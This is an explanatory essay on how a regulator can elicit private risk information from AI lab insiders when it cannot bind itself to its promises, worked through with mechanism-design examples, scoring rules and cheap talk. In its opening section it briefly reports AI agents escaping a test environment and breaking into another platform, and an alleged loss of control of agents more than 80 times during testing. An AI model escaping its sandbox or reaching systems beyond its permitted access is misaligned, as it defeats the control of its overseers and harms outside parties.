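# Eliciting Private Risk Information from AI Lab Insiders When the Regulator Cannot Commit

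## What do insiders know, and which promises must a regulator keep to hear it?

The labs that build the most capable AI systems know more about the dangers of those systems than any government does. Part of that knowledge is held by individual employees, such as an engineer who ran a test or a researcher who watched a colleague skip one. A regulator that wants to hear from them needs a scheme that makes it in their interest to tell the truth. Economists call the study of such schemes mechanism design. Its best-known theorem, the revelation principle, shows that if any scheme can reach an outcome, the regulator can also reach it by asking people what they know and making the truth their best answer. But the theorem assumes that the regulator keeps to its announced rules, even after it hears something that makes it want to break them. Real regulators change their minds, run short of money and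 answer to new governments, and insiders know this.

An *insider* here is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI lab who knows something about its risks that the regulator does not. The regulator is any public body with the power to restrict or stop a model.

### What an insider can see

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, lists safety practices and testing before release among the areas where outsiders lack information. The gap became more concrete in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed its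 part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, but the order of events is easy to check.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of the full set of incidents. Bonta also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies. These are allegations at the start of a lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After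 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

If Bonta is right, an attorney general with subpoenas has only a number, while some OpenAI employees know what the agents did in particular incidents and which procedures the staff skipped. They probably also have a view on whether the next incident will be worse.

An insider could prove some of this. An incident log, an evaluation result or an email that waives a required review is *hard evidence*, meaning that the regulator can check it once it has it. An insider can withhold such a document but cannot easily fabricate one. Other knowledge is only judgement. A researcher who has spent months with a model may put the chance of a serious accident at one in five, with only experience to support the estimate. No regulator can verify that figure, and a careless or resentful insider could just as easily state a false one. Skipped procedures fall in between. A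 written policy may prove what the lab should have done, but the only signs that nobody did it are a missing record and someone's word.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a nearly pure case of judgement. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. But Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon also said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure would cut corners later. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads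 alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Two well-placed people agreed in public about the danger, but neither identified a violation that a regulator could pursue.

Coxon did offer a reason to believe him. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from talking up its valuation. That makes him look sincere and is a decent answer to the suspicion that talk of doom is marketing, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. But it gives an agency no way to check his forecast.

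### Why insiders stay silent, and why some speak

The obvious cost of reporting is lost equity. An employee who quits or loses the job may forfeit unvested shares. One who stays and is never identified can also lose money, because the shares fall in value if the report leads the regulator to stop an important model.

Contracts are another reason for silence. On 4 June 2024 thirteen people who worked or had worked at leading labs published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, they argued, because those protections centre on illegal activity and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. They asked the companies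 for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks ("non-disparagement" terms), and not to punish critics through economic benefits that have already vested;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

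Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It is reasonable for a company to have a hotline, but it still sends concerns to the company, which is the arrangement the signatories had complained about.

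The clause on trade secrets deserves more attention because a useful warning about a model may have to describe how the lab trained it or how its safeguards work. The insider has to guess which details are part of the safety concern and which are trade secrets, and bears the legal risk of guessing wrong.

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard that guess can be. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to its offices for six days to investigate. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI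 told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. Balesni similarly said he was dismissed for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes.

OpenAI rejects this version. In its full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gave no further details, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

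Who is right may not matter much to a colleague who is wondering whether to talk to a regulator. A cautious employee will say less whether the three safety researchers misjudged or ignored the limits on outside contact, as OpenAI claims, or stayed within those limits and were not protected. OpenAI had invited METR, so someone who approaches a government agency uninvited has more reason to worry.

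*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the best systematic source on how typical this is. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and run from 1978 to 2020, so they predate the current labs. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of them, and the whistleblower's career suffered in 43–57% (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). Before they spoke, at least 47% of the whistleblowers faced social pressure, which covers much of what people mean by loyalty. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to lose more personally, because salaries are very large and the circle of researchers is small enough for gossip to spread.

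Beri and Baker found a moral motive for speaking in at least 87% of cases, a grudge in at least 33% and a financial motive in at least 27%. Many people had more than one motive. The low figure for money is weak evidence about whether rewards would work, since only four of the thirty used a legal process that could have paid them.

These percentages come from people who all spoke up, succeeded and became well known. The sample leaves out those whom fear kept silent, so it probably understates the deterrents. The researchers also had to infer motives from interviews and press coverage, where few people admit to a grudge. Still, mixed motives are a problem for any regulator, because concern about harm and resentment of a former boss can produce the same warning. When that warning is a judgement, the regulator has no document to help tell the two motives apart.

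### Mechanism, type, equilibrium and commitment

Four terms from economics make the regulator's problem precise.

A *mechanism* is the set of rules that determine what insiders may report and what happens as a result of each report. A hotline with a published reward is a mechanism. A yearly questionnaire is also a mechanism, even if nobody reads the answers.

The insider's *type* is what he or she privately knows. In real life this could be a long and messy list, but the simplest version has two types, an insider who knows the model is dangerous and one who knows it is safe.

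An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans, one for the insider and one for the regulator, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. The regulator must also draw sensible conclusions from what it hears, given the insider's plan. An equilibrium can leave the regulator uninformed. Suppose that insiders call every model safe, whatever they know. The regulator learns nothing from their reports, so it ignores them. If it ignores all reports, no insider gains anything by being more candid, so neither side has a reason to change its plan.

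*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself to an announced rule even when breaking it later would be better. The head of an agency may make a promise sincerely, but the agency lacks commitment if nothing will hold it to that promise a year later, when circumstances, and perhaps the head, have changed. A regulator with *limited commitment* can bind itself on some matters, such as payment, but not on others, such as what it does to the model.

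### Four promises, and how each can break

An insider who is thinking of reporting depends on up to four promises from the regulator: to act on the report only as announced, to pay a reward, to investigate by a stated rule, and to keep the source secret. Whistleblower statutes put some of these into law, but each promise can fail in a different way.

The promise about action is the hardest to believe, because the report itself creates the reason to break it. An agency might tell lab employees that a report of danger will lead to restrictions on a model but never to a full stop. Once a convincing report arrives, the agency believes the model is dangerous, and the public will blame it for any disaster. It has the legal power to stop the model, and only its promise gives it a reason not to.

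A scare adds to a regulator's temptation to break its promises. After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta asked a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. In the same month, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in one suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Neither suit broke a promise to an informant. But an employee at one of the other labs who had reported a modest problem in June, expecting a modest response, would have faced a very different climate by November.

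A regulator may also fail to keep a promise to act because it loses the power to do so. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that, he says, Anthropic had been quietly circulating. On his reading, the bill would take away US states' power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal stop orders would lapse after 45 days. This is one critic's account of a draft, but if a bill like that passed, a state agency could no longer keep a promise to act on a report.

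Payment has a simpler weakness, which is that the regulator already has the information by the time the reward falls due. It may then decide that the report was not decisive or that the insider took part in the wrongdoing, or the legislature may have cut the fund. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, awards 10–30% of the penalties it collects. This rule removes some of its discretion, but it also means there is no award without a sanction, and many of the dangers raised in the 2024 letter involved no breach of the law.

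Investigating tips takes staff time, so regulators tend to break this promise when their budgets are too small. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and that 47 people received an award. Critics estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift the tips. An agency with so few staff reads what it can and drops the rest, whatever its published procedure. It can also drop a case for worse reasons, such as preferring to believe a company's plausible story. The insider usually cannot tell why the agency dropped the case.

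An insider's anonymity can fail even when everyone means well. If only four people knew about a test result and the regulator asks the lab about it, the lab has four suspects. If the case goes to court, the company's lawyers will want to know where the evidence came from. In Beri and Baker's sample, four people sought anonymity and had it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked to publishers rather than to a regulator, so their cases are little evidence of how well agencies keep secrets.

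A change of government threatens all four promises at once. The Biden administration addressed the most capable AI models through Executive Order 14110, and the next administration rescinded it. New officials inherit the files, including the names in them, but made none of the promises. A researcher in her twenties who reports today has to consider whether several successive governments will keep them.

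One promise is a poor substitute for another. Perfect secrecy would protect an insider from dismissal, but not from the loss in the value of their shares when the regulator stops the model. A generous reward could make up for that loss, but only if someone reads the insider's report.

### The running example

A small example with hypothetical numbers helps distinguish these effects.

A lab has built a model that is dangerous with probability 0.3 and safe with probability 0.7. The regulator knows these odds and no more. One insider knows which it is. The regulator can leave the model alone, restrict it (by limiting who may use it, say) or halt it. What each side gets depends on the regulator's action and on the truth:

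| Regulator's action | Regulator's loss if dangerous | Regulator's loss if safe | Insider's payoff if dangerous | Insider's payoff if safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 20 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Restrict | 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Halt | 4 | 10 | −12 | −12 |

The regulator wants to minimize its loss, and the insider wants a payoff as close to zero as possible. The regulator loses 20 if a dangerous model runs freely and 4 if it halts that model, since even a justified halt is disruptive. It loses 10 if it halts a safe model, because that wastes something valuable.

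The insider's payoff falls by 5 if the regulator leaves a dangerous model alone, because the insider cares about the harm. It falls by 2 under restrictions, which delay work and make the insider's shares somewhat less valuable, and by 12 under a halt, which ends the project and wipes out the equity. The insider's report affects these payoffs only through what the regulator does. The basic example therefore leaves out rewards and retaliation, as if the insider were not paid for reporting and stayed anonymous.

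Suppose that no report arrives. The regulator weighs each action by the odds:

- leave alone: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6.0
- restrict: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2
- halt: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2

An uninformed regulator restricts the model and expects to lose 3.2. Restricting is the best action for any probability of danger between 0.125 and 0.8, but it is too lenient on a dangerous model and too strict on a safe one. A regulator that knew the truth would halt a dangerous model and leave a safe one alone, and would lose 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.2 on average. Learning what the insider knows is therefore worth up to 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0 to the regulator.

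The regulator and the insider both want to leave a safe model alone, and both would rather restrict a dangerous one than let it run. But the regulator would most like to halt a dangerous model, and the insider would rather say nothing and live with the danger than see the model halted.

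## Can a regulator that can commit make truth the best answer?

Suppose that a law fixes what the regulator will do after every possible report, and that no later official can depart from it. The regulator can still choose a tempting but bad rule, such as halting any model that the insider calls dangerous and leaving alone any model that the insider calls safe. In the running example, an insider who knows of a danger would rather accept it than a halt, and so calls the model safe. The regulator must then leave every model alone. It expects to lose 6.0, nearly twice what it would have lost by asking nobody.

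A gentler rule might work, but there are too many to check one at a time. The regulator could hold hearings, offer a sliding scale of responses, let the insider send a vague warning first and a precise one later, or choose its response at random. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check each rule separately.

### The revelation principle and its proof

If the regulator can commit, then for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is a direct mechanism (one that asks the insider for their type) with an equilibrium in which the insider tells the truth and each type gets what it got in the original equilibrium. Economists call a mechanism *incentive compatible* when the truth is the insider's best answer, given the consequences.

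The proof builds the direct mechanism from the original one. For example, an agency might use a form with three boxes labelled "no concern", "some concern" and "grave concern", and commit to leaving the model alone after the first answer, restricting it after the second and halting it after the third.

1. Work out what each type does with the form. An insider who knows of a danger would get −5, −2 or −12 from the three boxes, and ticks "some concern". An insider who knows that the model is safe would get 0, −2 or −12, and ticks "no concern".
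2. Put a machine between the insider and the form. The machine asks whether the model is dangerous or safe, then ticks the box that an insider of that type would have ticked.
3. Check whether lying to the machine pays. Someone who knows of a danger and answers "safe" makes the machine tick "no concern". But that person could have ticked "no concern" on the original form and preferred not to, because −5 is worse than −2. An insider with a safe model who answers "dangerous" likewise ends up with a box that he or she had already passed over.
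4. Throw away the form. The machine and the agency's rule together now amount to restricting the model after a report of danger and leaving it alone after a report of safety. Truth is the best answer, and the outcomes are the same as before.

The argument does not depend on there being three boxes. Let M be the set of messages that a mechanism allows, g(m) the regulator's action after message m, and s(t) the message that type t sends in equilibrium. Type t then does at least as well with s(t) as with any other message in M. The direct mechanism responds to a report of t with g(s(t)). An insider of type t who claims to be type t′ gets g(s(t′)), but type t could already have sent s(t′) in the original mechanism, so the claim cannot help. If a type randomises between messages, the direct mechanism randomises with the same odds. With several insiders, it chooses each one's message in this way,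 and the argument holds for each insider as long as the others are truthful. Commitment makes the regulator apply g even though the report now reveals the insider's type.

Allan Gibbard proved an early version in 1973, for procedures such as votes in which each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In 1979 Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin extended the idea to a wider class of social choices, and Roger Myerson extended it to people who have only probabilistic beliefs about what the others know. Myerson's 1982 version also covers people who take actions the designer cannot see.

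Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, point out that the theorem has two parts. A designer need only consider direct mechanisms and, within those, only equilibria in which people tell the truth. Krishna and Morgan put more weight on the first part because it makes an impossible search manageable.

### The best binding rule in the running example

With two types, a direct mechanism only has to specify what happens after a "dangerous" report and after a "safe" one. The table compares three binding rules. All three leave the model alone after a "safe" report, so an insider with a safe model gets 0 by telling the truth and −2 or worse by raising a false alarm. Only an insider who knows the model is dangerous might be tempted to lie.

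| What the regulator does after a report of danger | Insider's payoff from reporting the danger | Insider's payoff from calling the model safe | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | −12 | −5 | 6.0 (the insider lies) |
| Restrict | −2 | −5 | 1.8 |
| Halt with probability 0.3, otherwise restrict | −5 | −5 | 1.62 |

If the regulator commits to the rule "restrict if danger is reported, otherwise leave alone", telling the truth is strictly better than lying for both types. The regulator's expected loss is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.8, compared with 3.2 without a report.

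Lying leaves the insider 3 worse off than telling the truth under this rule, so the regulator can be somewhat harsher. If it responds to a report of danger by halting with probability q and restricting with probability 1 − q, telling the truth gives the insider −2 − 10q. This is at least the −5 from lying as long as q is no more than 0.3. At q = 0.3, the regulator's loss on a dangerous model falls from 6 to 5.4, and its expected loss falls to 0.3 × 5.4 = 1.62.

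The regulator could go further and discourage false claims of safety by threatening to halt a few of the models that insiders call safe. For each percentage point of these models it threatens to halt, it can halt dangerous models slightly more often, which gains it 0.0042, but it loses 0.07 by halting safe models unnecessarily. Restricting some of those models would be even worse, because an insider who is hiding a danger prefers restrictions to no action. So 1.62 is the best result that any direct mechanism can achieve without money, and by the revelation principle no form, hearing or negotiation can do better. This result captures 1.58 of the 2.0 that the insider's knowledge is worth.

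Still, the plain rule is probably better in practice. The lottery works only if the regulator knows exactly how much the insider minds an unchecked danger. If the insider's loss from that danger is 4 instead of 5, the insider calls the dangerous model safe and the regulator's loss rises to 6.0. The plain rule works on anyone who would rather see the model restricted than the danger left unchecked. In principle, the regulator could treat the strength of the insider's concern as part of the type and ask about it too, but it would then have to make truth the best answer to that question as well.

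### What the theorem leaves to the regulator

A regulator that knew the truth would lose only 1.2. No direct mechanism without money achieves a loss that low, so by the revelation principle, no mechanism of any kind without money does either. One of the main uses of the principle is to show that a goal is out of reach without checking every mechanism.

The theorem also guarantees only that truth is *an* equilibrium. Under the 0.3 lottery, an insider who knows of a danger gets −5 from either answer, so always calling the model safe is also an equilibrium. The regulator's expected loss is 1.62 if that insider tells the truth and 6.0 if they lie. Halting with probability 0.29 instead makes truth strictly better for the insider and adds only 0.006 to the regulator's expected loss. Ruling out untruthful equilibria is harder with several insiders, since each may lie because the others do.

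The theorem also does not specify who funds the rewards. A payment of 7 for each report of danger would make the halting rule work, because an insider who reported danger would get −12 + 7 = −5, the same as from silence. Insiders with safe models would still not raise false alarms, since they would get −5 instead of 0. The expected payment is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and it lowers the regulator's loss from 1.62 to 1.2. If the regulator counts money like any other loss, the rewards are not worthwhile, because they cost 2.1 and reduce the loss by only 0.42. A fine of 7 for concealment would give the insider the same incentive, but the regulator would have to prove later what the insider had known.

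Krishna and Morgan reach a similar conclusion in a richer setting. In their model, an expert advises a decision-maker on a project and always wants a somewhat larger one than the decision-maker does. The decision-maker can pay the expert but cannot impose fines. Enough money would fully align their interests, but the best contract never pays that much. Even when the decision-maker can commit to everything, it aligns their interests only in part.

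### Paying for an honest probability

The insider in the running example knows for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the researcher who puts the chance of a serious accident at one in five has only a probability, and that probability is his or her type. The regulator can ask for the probability and pay according to what happens later. A *scoring rule* is a formula for that payment, and it is *strictly proper* if reporting the insider's honest probability brings a higher expected payment than reporting any other number.

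The best-known example is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. The insider reports a probability r and pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the accident happens and r² if it does not. Take an insider who believes 0.2:

- Reporting 0.2 costs 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 on average.
- Reporting 0.5 costs 0.25.
- Reporting 0 costs 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.

An insider who believes p and reports r expects to pay (r − p)² more than an honest one, so telling the truth minimizes the expected penalty. (The regulator can pay a flat fee so that the insider comes out ahead overall.) This depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were simply the distance between the report and the outcome, an insider who believed the risk was 0.2 would expect to pay 0.32 for reporting it honestly and only 0.20 for reporting zero. Insiders would therefore learn to report small risks as zero.

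All this requires someone to observe the outcome. If the report leads the regulator to halt the model, the accident cannot happen and the forecast goes untested. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that a decision-maker can keep forecasters honest in such cases only by taking every action with some positive probability, whatever the report. A regulator would then occasionally have to allow a model it believed to be dangerous, to find out whether the insider was right.

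### When the report also decides what happens

A more basic difficulty would remain even if the truth always became known. The insider cares about both the score and what the regulator does with the report.

Suppose the insider in the running example now holds a probability that the model is dangerous, and the regulator wants to halt the model when that probability is above 0.8. A halt leaves the insider 10 worse off than restrictions do. To make accuracy matter more, the regulator multiplies the Brier penalty by a weight. An insider who is certain of danger can escape the halt by reporting just under 0.8. This raises the expected penalty by 0.04 times the weight, so the weight must be at least 250 to deter it. For an insider who believes 0.81, the required weight is 100,000. It grows without limit as the insider's belief approaches 0.8, so no finite weight deters every insider whose belief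 is above 0.8.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a general version. In their model, an agent wants permission to act and reports the chance that the action will succeed. A principal pays the agent by a strictly proper score and grants permission with a probability that depends on the same report. Some agents cannot be both truthful and rational if honesty does not already get them the best treatment and the chance of permission changes nonlinearly around their honest reports. An honest report maximizes the expected score, and the score curve is flat at its maximum, so a small exaggeration barely lowers the score. The gain in the chance of permission is proportional to the exaggeration, so it outweighs the loss.

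Lovén and Tarkoma credit the classical core of this result to Craig Boutilier and to work by Chen and others. They add that the principal's own choice of rule creates the problem. A straight-line rule would do limited damage because, under the Brier score, it shifts every agent's best report by the same amount, which the principal can subtract as long as reports stay away from the ends of the scale. But a straight-line rule cannot separate the agents who deserve permission from those who do not. Lovén and Tarkoma show that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the principal's best rule is never a straight line.

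A distorted report can still be useful, as their worked example shows. The principal wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 to an agent in units of the score. If the principal sets the bar at 0.4, agents with a chance between 0.1 and 0.4 exaggerate to clear it, because doing so lowers their expected score by less than 0.3² = 0.09. The principal therefore sets the bar at 0.7. An agent at exactly 0.4 is then indifferent between honesty and claiming 0.7, and agents below 0.4 would lose more from the claim than approval is worth. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, so the principal approves exactly the right agents despite the false reports.

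The same method also works for the insider, who understates whereas the agent exaggerates. With a weight of 250, the regulator could halt at any report above 0.6 instead of 0.8. Insiders whose belief is between 0.6 and 0.8 would report 0.6 and get restrictions, which is what the regulator wants for them. Anyone above 0.8 would have to understate by more than 0.2 to avoid a halt, and would lose more than 10 by doing so.

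This illustrates the revelation principle well, though it may look like a contradiction of it. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, the same machine would take the agent's reported probability and, if it is between 0.4 and 0.7, submit 0.7 on the agent's behalf. Telling the truth is then the agent's best choice, and the same agents get permission. However, the principal now scores the submitted number instead of the honest one. Lovén and Tarkoma rule this out in their main model by holding the score fixed, arguing that somebody other than the principal often sets it. When they let the principal redesign the payments, agents report truthfully again, but the sorting does not improve where the raised bar already worked.

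This result depends on two conditions. The principal must commit to the approval rule before the agent reports, because that order determines where the raised bar sits, and the prize must not be too large. In the example, if approval is worth more than 0.36, an agent just below 0.4 would gain from approval even if it had to claim certainty to get it, so no bar sorts correctly. If a decision changed the value of someone's shares by $1 million, the gap between the best and worst possible score would have to be about $2.8 million. Employees of AI labs can have stakes of that size, and a regulator that pays for forecasts would have to match them.

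### Proposals that question the developer

Recent work that treats AI regulation as a mechanism design problem mostly studies how to elicit information from companies, whose incentives differ from those of their staff. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, considers a developer whose belief about the harm a model may do is private and more optimistic than society's. A tax on actual damage does not restrain this developer enough, because an optimist expects to pay little. A tax on expected damage could work if it charged optimists more, but the regulator would need to know who they are. If it asks, optimists will feign pessimism to pay less.

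Guerreiro and colleagues' solution is for the regulator to test the AI model instead of asking the developer what it believes. When uncertainty is high, the regulator orders a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the model or make the developer withdraw it. In their theoretical model, this achieves the social optimum whatever the developer privately believes. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of a company limiting deployment in order to learn.

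The scheme needs no commitment because the regulator chooses its policy afresh in each period. Since everyone sees the trial results, the regulator never has to reward a developer for candour or refrain from using something the developer confided. But Guerreiro and colleagues say explicitly that extracting hidden information is not their central problem. The trial produces knowledge that neither side had before, and is much less useful for uncovering what someone already knows and is hiding. For example, a trial on users would not reveal which procedures a lab's staff had skipped. A trial is also of little use if nobody can reverse a release.

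In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose having companies reveal what they know by betting. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that limits its earnings according to how its model performs on tests. The regulator designs the licences so that providers can expect to recover the fee if their models comply with the rules, but not if they don't. Providers with non-compliant models then choose to stay out of the market.

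In one version, the provider bets repeatedly on its model's test results. Suppose the standard is 90% accuracy and the provider stakes its fee on a licence whose value is multiplied by 1.1 for each correct answer and by 0.1 for each wrong one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the provider can expect to gain 5% per question. At 90% it can expect to break even, and at 80% it can expect to lose 10%. The provider's willingness to bet therefore shows whether it believes its model meets the standard.

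Singh and colleagues tried a related design on bird photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appear against water, so a model can use the shortcut of classifying a bird from the background. The fee was 15, and a licence could be worth at most 250. The licence of a model trained to avoid the shortcut rose to the maximum, while the licence of a model that often relied on it never recovered the fee.

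They also prove that some rules are impossible to enforce in this way. Apart from meeting a technical condition about boundaries, an enforceable rule must forbid every random mixture of forbidden test results. In one experiment, the regulator bans three patterns of results, in each of which three possible outcomes occur with slightly unequal frequency. A provider with three banned models can pick one at random for each query and so produce the three outcomes equally often. That pattern isn't banned, so a regulator that checks each banned pattern separately grants a licence. If the regulator bans the mixtures too, it also shuts out any honest provider whose model produces the same pattern. Checklists tend to have this problem. A regulator may be able to enforce each item alone but not a rule that providers must pass all of them.

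These bets need many test results, which don't exist for the kind of rare disaster an insider might fear. The regulator must also let a provider that has paid its fee and passed its tests collect what the licence allows, even if the regulator has since become nervous about the model. Singh and colleagues assume the regulator will do this.

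## Why does truthful reporting fail without commitment?

Now suppose that no law binds the regulator. It can still announce that it will restrict a model if an insider reports danger and leave the model alone otherwise, but it is free to do something else once it has the report. The proof of the revelation principle then fails at its last step. The machine that replaced the form passes on only the word "dangerous", and the proof requires the regulator to respond with restrictions. But if the insider reports truthfully, the regulator learns from that word that the model is dangerous. A regulator that is sure of this loses 6 by restricting the model and only 4 by halting it, so it halts the model.

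The insider can predict this, and so does better by calling the model safe, just as under the binding rule to halt. If the regulator had been bound to restrict, the insider would have answered the same question truthfully.

An action is *sequentially rational* for the regulator if it is best given what the regulator believes when it acts. Here halting is sequentially rational and restricting is not.

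Doval and Skreta (2020) explain in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* that in a truthful equilibrium, the designer knows the agent's type as soon as the report arrives. An agent who expects the designer to react to that knowledge may prefer to misreport. Krishna and Morgan add that the agent will usually do better by withholding some information, so the designer doesn't learn everything. Later theorems restore part of the revelation principle, but they still don't allow a regulator to simply ask and expect the full truth.

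### Why hinting does not help

Perhaps the insider could hint at the danger without reporting it outright. Suppose the regulator lets insiders say whatever they like, from "no concerns" to "check the evaluation logs". After each message, the regulator revises its probability of danger (its *posterior belief*) and takes the action it then prefers. It leaves the model alone if the posterior is below 0.125, restricts it between 0.125 and 0.8, and halts it above 0.8.

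Changing how reports are worded doesn't help. If some message led the regulator to leave the model alone, every insider with a safe model would send it, because they prefer that response to any other. Any other message would then have to come from an insider who knows of a danger, so the regulator would halt the model on receiving one. Insiders who know of a danger want to avoid a halt, so they would send the reassuring message too. But if everyone sent it, the regulator would learn nothing and still put the chance of danger at 0.3, which is too high for it to leave the model alone. So no message can lead the regulator to leave the model alone. No message can lead to a halt either, because both types of insider would rather send one that leads to restrictions.

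The regulator therefore restricts the model whatever it hears. Its expected loss is 3.2, the same as if nobody had reported, compared with 1.8 under the binding rule "restrict if danger is reported". The power to halt the model raises the regulator's expected loss by 1.4, even though the regulator never uses it. The insider who knows of a danger gets −2 in both cases, but the insider with a safe model is worse off without the binding rule, because no report can convince the regulator that the model is safe.

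### Crawford and Sobel's model

Reports like these are *cheap talk*, meaning that making one has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, nobody can check it and it binds nobody. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that talk works very differently when interests coincide and when they clash. Crawford and Sobel (1982) wanted to understand the cases in between, where interests partly coincide, and their *Strategic Information Transmission* gave the standard analysis.

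Suppose the danger of an AI model is a number t between 0 and 1, rather than one of two types, with every value equally likely. Only the insider sees t. The regulator then chooses how severely to act, a, and wants the severity to match the danger, so it loses (a − t)². The insider would like a severity of t + b and loses (a − t − b)². The number b is the insider's bias, and both sides know it.

When b = 0.05, an insider who sees a danger of 0.40 wants a response of 0.45. If the regulator took reports at face value, the insider would report 0.45. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.05 from every report, the insider would report 0.50. Each further correction would lead the insider to exaggerate more, so the regulator cannot believe any precise number.

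A vague statement can be. Suppose the insider reveals only which of several intervals contains the danger. The regulator then acts at the midpoint of that interval. An insider who sees a danger exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise people just to one side of the border would switch. Call the border y and the outer ends of the two intervals x and z. The midpoints are (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2, and the insider's ideal response, y + b, must lie halfway between them. This simplifies to

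z − y = (y − x) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

For b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so the insider can convey at most three different messages. The first interval has length 0.4/3 = 0.133, and the borders are at 0.133 and 0.467. The regulator's expected loss is about 0.016. With no information, it would always choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, so three vague messages remove roughly four-fifths of the loss. The insider's expected loss falls by the same amount. As Wolitzky points out, with quadratic losses both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium, but neither can make a precise report credible.

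The number of messages falls quickly as the bias grows. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and at 0.25 or more the regulator learns nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018), an entry in an economics dictionary, states the general lesson that a single biased expert's advice becomes noisier as the bias increases.

A regulator that could commit would do much better even with a crude promise. If it bound itself to do whatever the insider recommended, the insider would recommend t + b. The regulator's action would always be slightly off, but it would lose at most b² = 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of its loss from cheap talk, which gives it only very rough information.

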